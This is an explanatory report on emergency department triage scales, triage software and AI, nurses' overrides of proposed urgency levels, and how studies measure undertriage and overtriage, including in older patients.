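# Human override of AI triage in emergency care: evidence from clinical triage and how to design and measure it

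## How emergency triage works and where AI enters it

Emergency triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Hospitals and telephone services use it because more people often seek help than staff can attend to at once, and order of arrival is a poor guide to danger. A nurse, or in some places a paramedic, gives each patient an acuity level (usually one of five urgency categories) that sets how soon a clinician should see them. In many places, software now proposes this level. Rule-based software applies written triage rules to the answers and vital signs the nurse enters, while AI triage uses patterns learned from data. The nurse can normally replace the proposed level with another. This is called an override, and it is often the patient's first protection when the software is wrong.

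### From the front door to the first doctor

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman walks into an emergency department with pain in her upper belly. She first meets a triage nurse or paramedic who, as Nova Scotia Health explains to patients, asks what brought her in, what conditions she has and what medicines she takes, then measures her vital signs. The pain began this morning, and she rates it 6 out of 10. Her pulse is 104, she breathes 18 times a minute and her temperature is 37.6 °C. Her systolic blood pressure (128) and oxygen saturation (96%) are unremarkable, and she is alert. She does not mention that she spent a week in intensive care two months ago.

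That is nearly all the information the nurse has. There are no blood results, scans or diagnosis yet, and the nurse has only a few minutes. Tina Vitale, an emergency department director who co-wrote the study behind Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity*, describes nurses deciding who gets the bed while they look at "a sea of other people presenting for care". Time is also limited before the assessment starts. *Triage Record Audit Criteria for CTAS Levels I to V* (2024), from Southern Health, a health region in Manitoba, allows less than 15 minutes between registration and triage.

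The level the nurse picks determines the woman's place in the queue, how closely staff watch her and often where she waits, since many departments run a separate fast track for minor problems. The Canadian guidelines, *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale Implementation Guidelines* (Murray, Bullard and Grafstein, 2004), recommend that a nurse check on waiting patients every 15 minutes at level 2, every 30 minutes at level 3, every hour at level 4 and every two hours at level 5. The level matters much less once a doctor or nurse practitioner has examined her.

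### How five scales reach a level

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is the main American triage scale. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it, while Kaiser Permanente puts the figure at two-thirds of hospitals. The nurse makes four decisions in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. If neither applies, the nurse estimates how many resources, meaning different kinds of test or treatment, the patient will probably need before being admitted or discharged. A patient who needs no resources is level 5, one who needs a single resource is level 4, and one who needs two or more is level 3. Ten blood tests count as one resource, but blood tests plus a scan count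 as two. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and considers a more urgent level if an adult has a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

The woman with belly pain will probably need blood tests and a scan, so she is assigned level 3. Her pulse of 104 then triggers the last check, in which the nurse must reconsider the level but decides whether to change it. Unlike the other scales here, the ESI has no target waiting times.

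In the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS), the nurse picks the patient's complaint from a standard list, which sets a minimum level, and then applies modifiers. First-order modifiers are vital signs, pain and the mechanism of an injury. Second-order modifiers are specific to particular complaints. Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues, in *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines*, give the example of "ripping" or "tearing" chest pain, which is assigned level 2 so that nurses do not miss a torn aorta. The patient gets the most urgent level that any modifier gives. New pain inside the head, chest or abdomen is level 3 if scored 4 to 7 out of 10 and level 2 if scored 8 or more. The same pain as a long-standing problem is one level less urgent. The woman's pain alone puts her at level 3. But Murray and colleagues list unexplained tachycardia (a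 fast pulse) among the signs of level 2, so a nurse who cannot attribute her fast pulse to pain or a hurried walk has grounds for moving her up.

*Pediatric emergency triage systems* lists the Canadian targets for attending to patients: immediately at level 1, within 15 minutes at level 2, 30 minutes at level 3, 60 minutes at level 4 and two hours at level 5. Bullard and colleagues kept those targets in 2016, although few departments can meet them. They also added a frailty modifier that moves vulnerable patients, including most people over 80, from levels 4 and 5 to level 3. CAEP, the Canadian physicians' association, has since rolled out another revision, published in 2025.

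In the Manchester Triage System, which began in Manchester in the 1990s and has spread across Europe, the nurse chooses one of 53 flowcharts based on the patient's symptoms. *Manchester Triage System* (Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad, 2026) describes how the nurse then checks for "discriminators", signs whose presence or absence determines the patient's category. Some discriminators, such as a threat to life, apply to every patient, while others, such as pain typical of a heart problem, apply only to a specific complaint. Each category has a colour and a maximum wait, from red (0 minutes) to blue (240 minutes). Any high-risk discriminator moves the patient to a more urgent colour, a deliberate bias toward caution. Nurses may override the colour if they justify and document the change.

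*The South African Triage Scale (SATS) Training manual 2012*, from the Department of Health in Cape Town, combines lists of clinical signs with a points score. Staff look first for emergency signs, which send a patient straight to resuscitation, and then for "very urgent" and "urgent" signs. Next they add up points for mobility, breathing, pulse, blood pressure, temperature, alertness and injury. A total of 7 or more is red, 5 or 6 is orange (treatment within 10 minutes), 3 or 4 is yellow (within an hour), and 0 to 2 is green (within four hours). The woman scores 1 for her breathing rate and 1 for her pulse, which would make her green. But abdominal pain is an urgent sign, so she becomes yellow and her target drops from four hours to one. A senior nurse or doctor may then override the result. The software company Bliksund describes this as a power to upgrade.

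If she had telephoned a Dutch out-of-hours service instead, the nurse could not have seen her or measured her vital signs. The Netherlands Triage Standard (NTS), partly derived from the Manchester system, is a program for that situation. The nurse first checks airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, then picks one of 56 complaints and enters the caller's answers (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020, *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*). The program generates an urgency level after "approximately five questions" (*Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*). U0 and U1 mean an ambulance, U2 means medical help within an hour, U3 within three hours, U4 within a day, and U5 means advice only.

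All five rely on the nurse's judgment at some point, although they look like algorithms. In the ESI, the nurse estimates the resources a patient will need and decides whether the patient is "high-risk". In CTAS, the nurse has to judge whether this patient's pulse has an explanation. On the telephone, the nurse chooses the complaint, and every later question depends on that choice.

### The kinds of triage software

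Rule-based software puts one of these scales on a screen. Examples include the NTS and Taiwan's standard emergency protocol, a computerised descendant of CTAS described in *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity*. Canadian hospitals use eCTAS, which, according to *Consistency of triage scores by presenting complaint*, was designed to make nurses apply the scale more uniformly. Such programs predictably miss whatever the rules or the latest update left out. Southern Health warns its nurses about one such gap, which would affect the woman with belly pain. In an older patient with a possible infection, 37.5 °C should count as a fever, but the region's software does not flag it, so a nurse who thinks it matters has to override the software manually.

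Developers fit a learned risk model to the records of past patients. The model returns a probability, such as the probability of hospital admission, and somebody must choose cut-offs to convert it into a triage level. It is attractive mainly because it can use information the nurse has no time to read. The ESI does not draw on the electronic health record, so the woman's stay in intensive care affects her level only if she or the nurse mentions it. A model connected to the record could include it. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente are developing one model to identify patients who will probably need hospitalization and another to identify those whom an urgent care clinic could treat. *Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events* covers similar Dutch work on telephone triage of callers who are short of breath.

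Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take the nurse's free-text notes and return a triage level with a written explanation. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* (Hong, Crowder and colleagues) reviewed forty studies of AI and machine learning in triage, found in searches up to April 2026. The review found that generative models were fast but tended to rate patients as more urgent than they were.

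Patient-facing tools, such as online symptom checkers, can use any of these methods, but no nurse is there to override the output. The patient reads it at home and decides alone whether to come in.

As of 2026, rule-based software is the most established kind, and entire national services run on it. Machine-learned risk models are available to triage nurses in some hospitals and still in development in others. The evidence on language models comes mostly from experiments, and Hong and colleagues call the real-world integration of AI tools into nursing work "poorly defined". The public has had access to symptom checkers for years, and anyone can describe symptoms to a general chatbot. This uneven adoption affects the evidence on overrides, because nurses' longest experience of overruling a machine is with programs that contain no machine learning.

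### Override, escalation and re-triage

Suppose the software proposes level 3 for the woman, but the nurse thinks she looks worse than her numbers and enters level 2. This is an upward override, and entering level 4 would be a downward one. Local rules can treat the two differently. When a patient's pain score does not match how the patient looks, Southern Health lets nurses lower the urgency by at most one level or raise it as far as they judge right, with the reason recorded in either case.

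Suppose the nurse leaves the 3 in place but asks a senior doctor to come and look. This is escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more authority, skill or time, and it doesn't require a change of level. Erkelens and colleagues studied Dutch calls about possible strokes and found that the triage nurse consulted the supervising general practitioner in about six out of ten. The South African manual makes escalation part of the procedure for an adult who is not fully alert. The patient gets a finger-prick glucose test, and the nurse then hands them over to a senior professional.

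Forty minutes later the woman is still in the waiting room. Her pain is now 9 and her pulse 118, so a second nurse reassesses her and gives her level 2. This is re-triage rather than an override, since the first level may have been right when the first nurse gave it. Under the Canadian guidelines, the first level stays on the record permanently, and the nurse writes any reassessment level beside it. The Emergency Nurses Association instead allows an amended ESI level until a provider sees the patient, provided the nurse documents the change in condition, the reason and the action taken. If a hospital stores only the latest level, anyone counting overrides later may include changes made because the patient got worse, not because a nurse disagreed with the first level.

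The opposite problem is an unrecorded override, where the nurse changes the urgency but the system does not show it. Erkelens and colleagues listened to recordings in which a nurse promised the caller an ambulance at once while the level in the system stayed at U3. In around 20% of the calls, they could not tell the final urgency even from the recording, so a panel of three general practitioners decided it. The NTS has a field for the reason behind an override, but nurses can finish the call without filling it in.

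### Why moving one patient up makes others wait

A triage level describes one patient, but it also affects how long others wait. Murray and colleagues define urgency as relative to the other patients waiting. Suppose ten people are waiting and a treatment space opens every 20 minutes. If a nurse overrides the triage order and moves a patient from eighth place to second, that patient gets in two hours sooner, but six others each wait 20 minutes longer. The total waiting time is unchanged, so whether the override was wise depends on the other six patients' conditions.

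Undertriage is giving a patient a less urgent level than her condition needs, which puts her at risk. Overtriage is giving her a more urgent level than she needs, which mainly disadvantages the patients she overtakes. A nurse who moved every doubtful case up would rarely undertriage, but level 2 would soon hold half the waiting room, and staff could no longer use it to decide whom to see first. A similar problem already exists in the middle of the ESI. In Kaiser Permanente's study of more than 5 million visits, over 60% were at level 3, so staff need something other than the level to decide the order within that group.

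Treating triage as zero-sum assumes fixed capacity, but better sorting can ease that limit a little. When a public hospital in Cape Town introduced the South African scale, average waits fell by 82% for red patients and fell significantly for every other group except green. A high triage level also doesn't always have to put a patient at the front of the queue. Bullard and colleagues give the example of people who arrive stable after a dangerous accident. These patients get level 2 because of what might be wrong, but staff should place them where someone can watch them, without displacing lower-level patients in more distress.

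Crowding also affects the triage level nurses assign. Li, McLeod and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency department overcrowding*, describe more than three decades of demand exceeding capacity in Canada. Murray and colleagues had earlier observed nurses choosing levels to fit the waits their department could achieve. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that colleagues press triage nurses to downgrade patients when the department is full, and it dropped two questions from the 2023 version of the ESI partly to stop bed availability from influencing the decision. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* reports that Dutch nurses overrule the software sometimes on instinct and sometimes because the care centre has a busy schedule. A downward override may therefore reflect a judgment about the patient or a shortage of appointments, and the two look identical in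 the data unless the nurse recorded a reason.

### The basic measures of accuracy

To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, which is the triage level a study treats as correct, based on something like later outcomes or an expert panel's judgment. For example, 100 of 1,000 patients might be urgent by the reference standard.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triaged as urgent | 80 | 180 | 260 |
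| Triaged as not urgent | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Triage missed 20 urgent patients, so undertriage is 2% of all patients. It placed 180 non-urgent patients in the top row, so overtriage is 18%. Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom triage catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom triage correctly leaves in the lower group, here 720 of 900, also 80%. Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity, because a lower threshold for "urgent" brings in more urgent patients and more non-urgent ones. Bullard and colleagues acknowledge that CTAS is "highly sensitive but not specific".

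A nurse who sees a patient's triage level can use predictive values to judge how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the chance that a patient triaged as urgent really is urgent, which here is 80 of 260, or 31%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a patient triaged as not urgent really is not, which is 720 of 740, or 97%. Both depend heavily on the share of patients who are urgent. If half were urgent, roughly as in the Dutch stroke calls, the same tool with sensitivity and specificity still at 80% would have a much higher positive predictive value and a much lower negative one, both 80%. A predictive value measured in a hospital therefore can't be assumed to hold for a telephone line.

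On a scale with five or six levels, grouping levels together can also hide undertriage. *Aspects of triage for infants* (Hopman, Talsma and colleagues, 2025) summarises a test in which 116 triage staff used the NTS on 40 fictional child cases. Of their ratings, 62.3% matched an expert panel's, 17.4% were too low and 20.2% were too high. Sensitivity for high urgency was 85%, but this figure groups U0, U1 and U2 together. A child who needed an ambulance but was rated U2 therefore counts as undertriaged in the 17.4% and as correctly identified in the 85%.

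Kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two nurses each call half of 100 patients urgent, they would agree on 50 by chance. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each instead calls only 10 patients urgent and they never pick the same one, they still agree on 80 patients, all of them non-urgent. But they would now agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. The low value is appropriate because the nurses did not agree on any urgent case.

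On scales with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a one-level disagreement less than a three-level one. The choice of weights changes the result. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* compares CTAS, reduced to three colours, with another triage method in Saudi Arabia, and reports a kappa of 0.841 with one common weighting and 0.881 with another for the same patients. A high kappa does not show that either rater was right, since two nurses with the same training can make the same mistake.

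## Undertriage and overtriage: how triage errors are counted

Whether an override counts as right depends on the reference standard, and the same override can be right by one reasonable standard and wrong by another. Suppose the nurse changes the software's level 3 to a level 2 for the woman with belly pain. If a scan then shows a perforated bowel and surgeons operate within the hour, nearly everyone will call the override right. If the scan is clear and she goes home with antacids, a researcher who judges by outcomes will probably count the override as overtriage, even if an experienced colleague at the same desk would also have chosen level 2.

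Researchers have not settled on a gold standard for a patient's true urgency. Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, reviewed 66 studies and found only proxies. Hospital admission was the most common (47 studies), followed by length of stay in the department (27), the tests and treatments used (14), admission to intensive care (13) and death in the department (12). Nine studies used expert opinion. Two-thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, often because the people who collected the outcomes already knew the triage level.

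### Four reference standards and what each one misses

Later outcomes are the easiest standard to apply at scale, because a computer can extract admissions, operations and deaths from millions of records. But they mostly measure how ill a patient turned out to be, whereas triage is about how long the patient could safely wait. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients*, a study of two hospitals, counted direct transfer to an operating theatre as a sign of high urgency. That rule may have classed people with broken ankles as undertriaged because they needed prompt surgery, although they were in no danger.

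Deaths can mislead in a similar way. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a comparison in which in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 12.4% under the Netherlands Triage Standard, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 0.8% under the ESI. The researchers behind the comparison suggested that the ESI carries a lower risk of undertriage. They may be right, but part of the gap could reflect which patients each system puts in its bottom category. For example, someone with advanced cancer can arrive with no urgent problem and die in hospital ten days later.

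Triage also influences the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that the triage level affects how many tests doctors order and whether they admit the patient. If so, a patient whom a nurse moves up to level 2 may get an extra test because of the new level, and researchers may then count that test as evidence that level 2 was correct.

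An expert panel can recognise when an admission was unrelated to urgency, but it has to rely on the written record. In Botswana, Tshitenge, Ogunbanjo and Mbuka (2016), in *The effectiveness of the South African Triage Toll use*, had a family physician and a trainee re-score 315 records from a district hospital. They agreed with the triage nurse in 64% of cases, a kappa of 0.4, and put 63 patients in the very urgent category, compared with the nurses' 15. The paper reports 28% overtriage and 8.6% undertriage, and suggests that such rates could be acceptable. However, its table shows that these labels are reversed, because the 28% are patients whom the nurses rated *less* urgent than the panel did. The true undertriage rate is therefore nearly three times the 10% limit that the paper cites for the South African scale.

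The treating doctor knows far more about a patient than a panel reviewing notes. At a large hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, doctors entered their own ESI level at the end of every visit for administrative reasons. Hinson and colleagues compared these with the nurses' levels for 96,071 adult visits, after merging the five levels into high, moderate and low. They classed the nurse's triage as inaccurate in 16,426 visits (17%). Doctors placed 18.4% of the nurses' low group in a higher group. These undertriaged patients had more admissions and critical outcomes than the rest of the low group, which Hinson and colleagues treat as validation of the doctors' scores. However, the doctors knew those outcomes when they chose the level, which weakens the validation. Hindsight also makes the doctor's score a poor guide to what the nurse could have known. For example, a doctor who has seen a torn aorta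 on a scan can't easily judge the patient as the nurse first saw him, as a man with back pain.

A blinded second nurse comes closest to facing the same decision as the first. In *Evaluation of the Implementation of a Real Time Electronic Triage Decision-Support Tool* (McLeod, 2020), an auditor sat in on 1,491 triage assessments in seven Ontario departments and gave each patient a CTAS level without seeing the nurse's. The auditor was the province's master trainer for the scale, with 22 years of experience, but could only listen, so if the nurse forgot to ask about chest pain, the auditor lacked that information too. More importantly, this standard can't detect errors in the scale itself, and it counts a nurse who departs from the scale for a good reason as wrong.

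### The Kaiser Permanente studies

Researchers at Kaiser Permanente judged triage by the care patients later received, using more detailed rules than admission alone. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first sorted treatments into four tiers. Level 1 is lifesaving care within an hour of arrival, such as a ventilator, a transfusion or admission to intensive care (death in the department also counts). Level 2 is mostly the same care given later, plus certain critical drugs and non-invasive breathing support. Levels 3 and 4 cover less critical treatment. The team then combined these tiers with the ESI's count of resources.

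| ESI level the nurse gave | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Fewer than two resources and no level 1 or 2 intervention |
| 2 | A level 1 intervention | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | A level 1 or 2 intervention | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | More than one resource, any listed intervention, or hospital admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, any listed intervention, or hospital admission | – |

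The woman with belly pain has blood tests and a scan, which count as two resources. If nothing critical follows, levels 3 and 2 are both correct under these rules, because the test for overtriage is the same at both levels. If she later needs a level 2 intervention, level 3 is undertriage and the override to level 2 is correct. Under this standard, then, an override from 3 to 2 can correct undertriage but will almost never count as overtriage. Anyone who used the standard to judge overrides would have to allow for that.

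By these rules, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%. Only about a third of the undertriage met the team's stricter definition of "meaningful", which for a patient at level 3 or 4 meant needing a level 1 or 2 intervention. About a quarter of the overtriage was meaningful, which meant that a patient at level 2 or 3 went home without using any resources. Undertriage rates varied threefold between departments, and errors also differed by patients' age and race.

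The nurses did worse with the most urgent patients. Of those who had a level 1 or 2 intervention, 65.9% had been given an ESI level of 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving treatment but had been sent to wait at level 4, and patients in septic shock who had been given level 3. Specificity was 83.4%.

How reliable these figures are depends on the definitions. In a final check of 200 records, clinicians who could not see the algorithm's classification agreed with it 96% of the time. But the same eight clinicians had written the rules, so the check mainly shows that the computer applied the rules as they intended. Their disagreements with it were due to pain, long consultations and psychosocial problems, which the electronic record captures poorly. The study also excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them, so the 3.3% would not include someone who was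 assigned level 4, left after four hours and collapsed at home. The results apply to version 4 of the ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association replaced in 2023.

The same health system's study of children, *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), produced much worse figures. Of 1,016,816 visits, nurses triaged 34.1% correctly, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025), an appraisal for clinicians by the Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine, accepts that the ESI is often inaccurate in children but doubts the size of the error. It notes that the definitions came from eight people and that others might not accept them. A child who got sicker while waiting could also be counted as the triage nurse's error. The records did not reliably capture specialist consultations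 or simple procedures such as stitching a cut, so the researchers left them out of the resource count. A child who needs only stitches is a reasonable level 4, but the algorithm counts no resources and records overtriage. Cuts are common in children, so this could account for a fair number of the overtriage cases.

Rates this high can also arise when nurses follow the scale. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, studied 74,564 visits for behavioural health problems and classed 57% as overtriaged and 8% as undertriaged. The ESI tells nurses to assign level 2 to a child who is a danger to themselves or others, and *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale* reports that most children with behavioural symptoms are assigned that level. A second nurse would also assign level 2 to a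 suicidal teenager. If that counts as overtriage, the scale is causing it, and urging nurses to apply the scale more carefully won't help.

The Kaiser Permanente team has since studied whether mistriage slows care. In Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, undertriaged patients with high-acuity needs waited 8 minutes longer than correctly triaged ones, after adjustment for other differences. Overtriaged low-acuity patients waited 3 minutes longer than correctly triaged low-acuity patients and spent 42 minutes longer in the department, possibly because they missed the fast track. These small delays offer some reassurance that staff often notice a sick patient whatever triage level was assigned. But an average of 8 minutes could combine many patients whom staff recognized as sick immediately with a few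 who waited for hours, and 8 minutes matters far more in septic shock than in most other conditions.

### Why the Manchester system's accuracy varied between hospitals

One large test of the Manchester system covered 288,663 patients at two hospitals in Rotterdam and one in Lisbon. Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues (2017), in *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, had six specialists build a reference standard with three categories. Patients belonged in the top one if they had very abnormal vital signs or reduced consciousness, died in the department, went to intensive or high care, or had emergency surgery within four hours. Hospital admission, intravenous treatment or a nebuliser put them in the middle one. Everyone else went in the bottom one. These are the results for adults:

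| | Erasmus MC, Rotterdam | Maasstad, Rotterdam | Fernando Fonseca, Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult patients | 19,398 | 25,500 | 177,705 |
| Undertriage | 11.5% | 6.2% | 14.1% |
| Overtriage | 26.9% | 44.0% | 34.3% |
| Sensitivity for the top category | 47% | 72% | 87% |
| Specificity | 94% | 87% | 84% |
| Sensitivity for intensive care or death in the department | 80% | 86% | 84% |

Zachariasse and colleagues think the mix of patients explains much of the variation. Erasmus MC is a university hospital that takes complex cases, and patients with a rare disease or several chronic diseases are hard to fit to a flowchart. In Lisbon, where many people struggle to see a family doctor, many patients come to the emergency department with minor complaints. Nurses may also apply the criteria more strictly where urgent patients are rare.

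Some of the variation comes from the measurement. The Lisbon hospital had no data on high-care admission or emergency surgery, so patients who belonged in the top category for those reasons were left out of it, and any misses among them weren't counted. Hospitals may also differ in whom they admit or put on a drip. The researchers assumed that any vital sign nobody had measured was normal, which is usually reasonable. But if a nurse underestimates a patient's urgency and therefore doesn't take a pulse, the standard may also classify the patient as not urgent, so the error isn't counted.

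At Erasmus MC, the same nurses' decisions about adults had a sensitivity of 47% against the specialists' top category but 80% against intensive care or death. The gap between hospitals also narrowed to a few percentage points on the second measure. In the 2019 review, Zachariasse and colleagues found that sensitivity for intensive care admission still ranged from 58% to 88% among studies of adults, with no clear link to how busy a department was or how ill its patients were. About three-quarters of the studies were each done at a single hospital, so a department can't safely assume that a published figure applies to it.

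### How often nurses agree on a level

Before the Ontario departments adopted eCTAS, their nurses assigned the same triage level as McLeod's auditor for 75.4% of patients (unweighted kappa 0.63). Of the 185 disagreements, 178 were by one level. With the software, exact agreement rose to 92.7% and kappa to 0.89. Undertriage fell from 12.6% to 2.2%, and overtriage fell from 12.0% to 5.1%.

This is a large improvement in consistency, but it doesn't show that patients got safer levels. The auditor and the software both apply the CTAS guidelines, so a program that gets nurses to follow the guidelines will almost automatically bring their levels closer to the auditor's. The nurses also knew that someone was watching, and the auditor came only on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m.

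Agreement elsewhere has often been lower. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review that rated most of the evidence as low quality, includes a test in which 31 nurses used the Australasian scale on ten written cases. Exact agreement ranged from 38.7% at level 5 to 79% at level 3. The review also includes a study in which two nurses separately assessed 569 real patients with an earlier computerised version of CTAS, with an unweighted kappa of 0.40. McLeod gives weighted values from the same study of 0.52 ("moderate") and 0.66 ("good"). In an early test of CTAS on written cases, doctors and nurses agreed exactly 54% of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.80. Published values for the ESI range from 0.46 to 0.91, according to Hinson and colleagues. Without knowing the weighting, a reader can't tell how much of that range reflects real differences in agreement.

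Written cases probably flatter the nurses anyway, because everyone reads the same facts. In a real department, two nurses may ask different questions.

If trained nurses without decision support disagree with an expert on a quarter of patients, nearly always by one level, then many one-level overrides will be within the normal range of disagreement. To show that these overrides were mistakes, a study would need a large number of them or a better standard than one colleague's judgment.

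### Two patients the definitions handle badly

A man who takes insulin arrives tired and sweaty. The software proposes level 3, but the nurse suspects low blood sugar and enters level 2. A colleague checks his sugar with a finger-prick within minutes and gives him glucose by mouth. He recovers and goes home.

Under the Kaiser Permanente rules, this is overtriage. Bedside tests and oral medicines don't count as resources, so the patient used none, and the case even meets the stricter definition of meaningful overtriage. If the nurse had accepted level 3 and the patient had worsened until he needed intravenous concentrated glucose, level 3 would have counted as undertriage and level 2 as correct. The rules can therefore count the nurse's decision as an error because it worked. This may not be rare. Concentrated glucose was the most common drug behind undertriage at level 3 in the adult study,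 with 11,984 visits, and Sax and colleagues suggest that earlier sugar checks and food might help such patients. A standard based on intensive care or death would also miss the benefit. The treating doctor could give the nurse credit if the notes explain what happened. A blinded second nurse would judge the decision before anyone knew the outcome, so the recovery couldn't count against it.

The second patient is an 84-year-old man with dementia and a grazed hand. He can safely wait for hours, so the nurse gives him level 4. But his wife, who looks after him, is in hospital and nobody can take him home, so the hospital admits him. Under the Kaiser Permanente rules he is undertriaged, because any admission from level 4 counts. If he had only a blood test, levels 1, 2 and 3 would have been overtriage and level 5 undertriage, so no level would have been correct. In the Manchester study, his admission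 would have put him in the middle category, whose patients should be seen within an hour. A panel or the treating doctor could disregard the admission because it was for social reasons. A second nurse would have agreed that he could wait.

The children's study has a related rule. MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* lists a social work consultation during a stay of at least two hours among the events that the researchers treated as level 2. This is reasonable, since some of these children may be in danger at home. But a delay in seeing the social worker can push a stay past two hours, and a correct level 3 is then counted as undertriage.

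### How a low undertriage rate can hide missed patients

Studies usually report undertriage as a share of all patients. Because very few patients are critically ill, this rate can be low even when triage misses many of them. If 30 of 1,000 patients need critical care and triage misses 10, undertriage of critical patients is only 1% of visits, but triage has missed a third of the patients who needed critical care. A department that assigned every patient to level 3 would have an undertriage rate of only 3% under the Kaiser Permanente rules, without identifying any of the critically ill patients.

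The real figures follow the same pattern. Of the adults in the Kaiser Permanente study who needed lifesaving care within an hour of arrival, nurses had put 14.1% at level 3, 4 or 5. That is one in seven of the patients for whom triage matters most. It is also only 4,014 people, or less than 0.1% of all visits, so a hospital could eliminate every one of these errors without visibly changing its overall undertriage rate. (Another 46.8% were at level 2. The study counts them as undertriaged too, but it's a much milder error, since staff treat level 2 as high priority.)

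*Implementation of triage in a pediatric emergency department* reports an undertriage rate of 7.6% with the South African scale and concludes that this is within accepted limits. The rate is roughly the share of children triaged as "non-urgent" who were later admitted. However, 45.1% of the 372 children admitted had been triaged as non-urgent, and a parent whose child needed a hospital bed would find this figure more informative than the 7.6%. Admission is a loose proxy for urgency, though, and some of those children could no doubt have waited safely.

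A high undertriage rate can also mislead. In the Manchester study, the Lisbon hospital had the highest undertriage of adults (14.1%) but also the best sensitivity for the top category (87%). Most of its undertriaged patients must have belonged in the middle category and been placed in the bottom one, for example people who later needed a drip. Erasmus MC had less undertriage (11.5%) but missed more than half of its most urgent adults. Missing data probably inflate Lisbon's sensitivity somewhat. Even so, someone who ranked the three hospitals by undertriage alone would put Lisbon last and might conclude that its nurses should learn from Erasmus MC.

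## Which patients are undertriaged: older and minority patients

An overall undertriage rate can also hide differences between groups of patients. The concern for older people is mostly clinical, because serious illness often looks milder at 85 than at 35. Nurses may also give Black and Hispanic patients less urgent triage levels than they give White patients with the same illness.

### Why older patients can look less urgent than they are

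Triage scales rely heavily on vital signs and mostly apply the same cut-offs to every adult. Ruge, Malmer and colleagues (2019), in *Age is associated with increased mortality in the RETTS-A triage scale*, point out that these cut-offs are unreliable in elderly patients and that most scales don't include age. A systolic blood pressure of 115 is healthy in a 30-year-old, but in an 80-year-old whose pressure is usually 165, it may be a sign of internal bleeding. Many older people develop little fever with a serious infection, which is presumably why Southern Health uses a lower fever threshold for them.

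Medicines can also hide a warning sign. Beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure and heart disease, slow the heart and limit how much it speeds up under stress. If the 71-year-old woman with belly pain took one, her pulse might be 84 instead of 104, even though she would be just as ill. The last check in the ESI would then give the nurse no reason to reconsider level 3, and a Canadian nurse would no longer have grounds for choosing level 2.

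Older patients' complaints can also be hard to classify, and most triage scales start from the complaint. An older patient may report only weakness, or a relative may say that she is "not herself", and neither fits a flowchart well. Ruge and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about half of older patients with non-specific complaints and a low triage priority had an acute illness.

Even patients with well-known emergencies often don't report the textbook symptom. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,929 Kaiser Permanente adults with a torn aorta, bleeding around the brain or a major heart attack. Only 48% of those with a torn aorta complained of chest pain, and 46% of those with a brain bleed complained of headache. Nurses put 30% of the torn aorta patients and 39% of the brain bleed patients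 at level 3. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited 9 minutes longer for a doctor to order the scan and spent 64 minutes longer in the department. Undertriaged heart attack patients had no such delay, probably because nurses in these departments follow a protocol for a rapid heart tracing whatever the triage level.

### Deaths among older patients at low-urgency levels

*Performance of the Manchester triage system in older emergency department patients* (Brouns, Mignot-Evers and colleagues, 2019) compared 7,108 visits by people aged 65 and over with 13,767 by younger adults at one Dutch teaching hospital. It measured how well the Manchester triage colours predicted outcomes, using the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The colours predicted hospital admission about equally well in older patients (0.74) and younger ones (0.76). They predicted death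 in hospital less well in older patients (0.71 against 0.79), although the figure for younger patients is uncertain because few of them died.

Of the older patients whom nurses marked green, the lowest category this hospital used, 47 (1.7%) died in hospital, compared with 8 (0.1%) of the younger green patients. The colours were least informative for older patients with medical rather than surgical problems. In that group, 3.5% of green patients and 4.9% of yellow patients died, a difference that could be due to chance.

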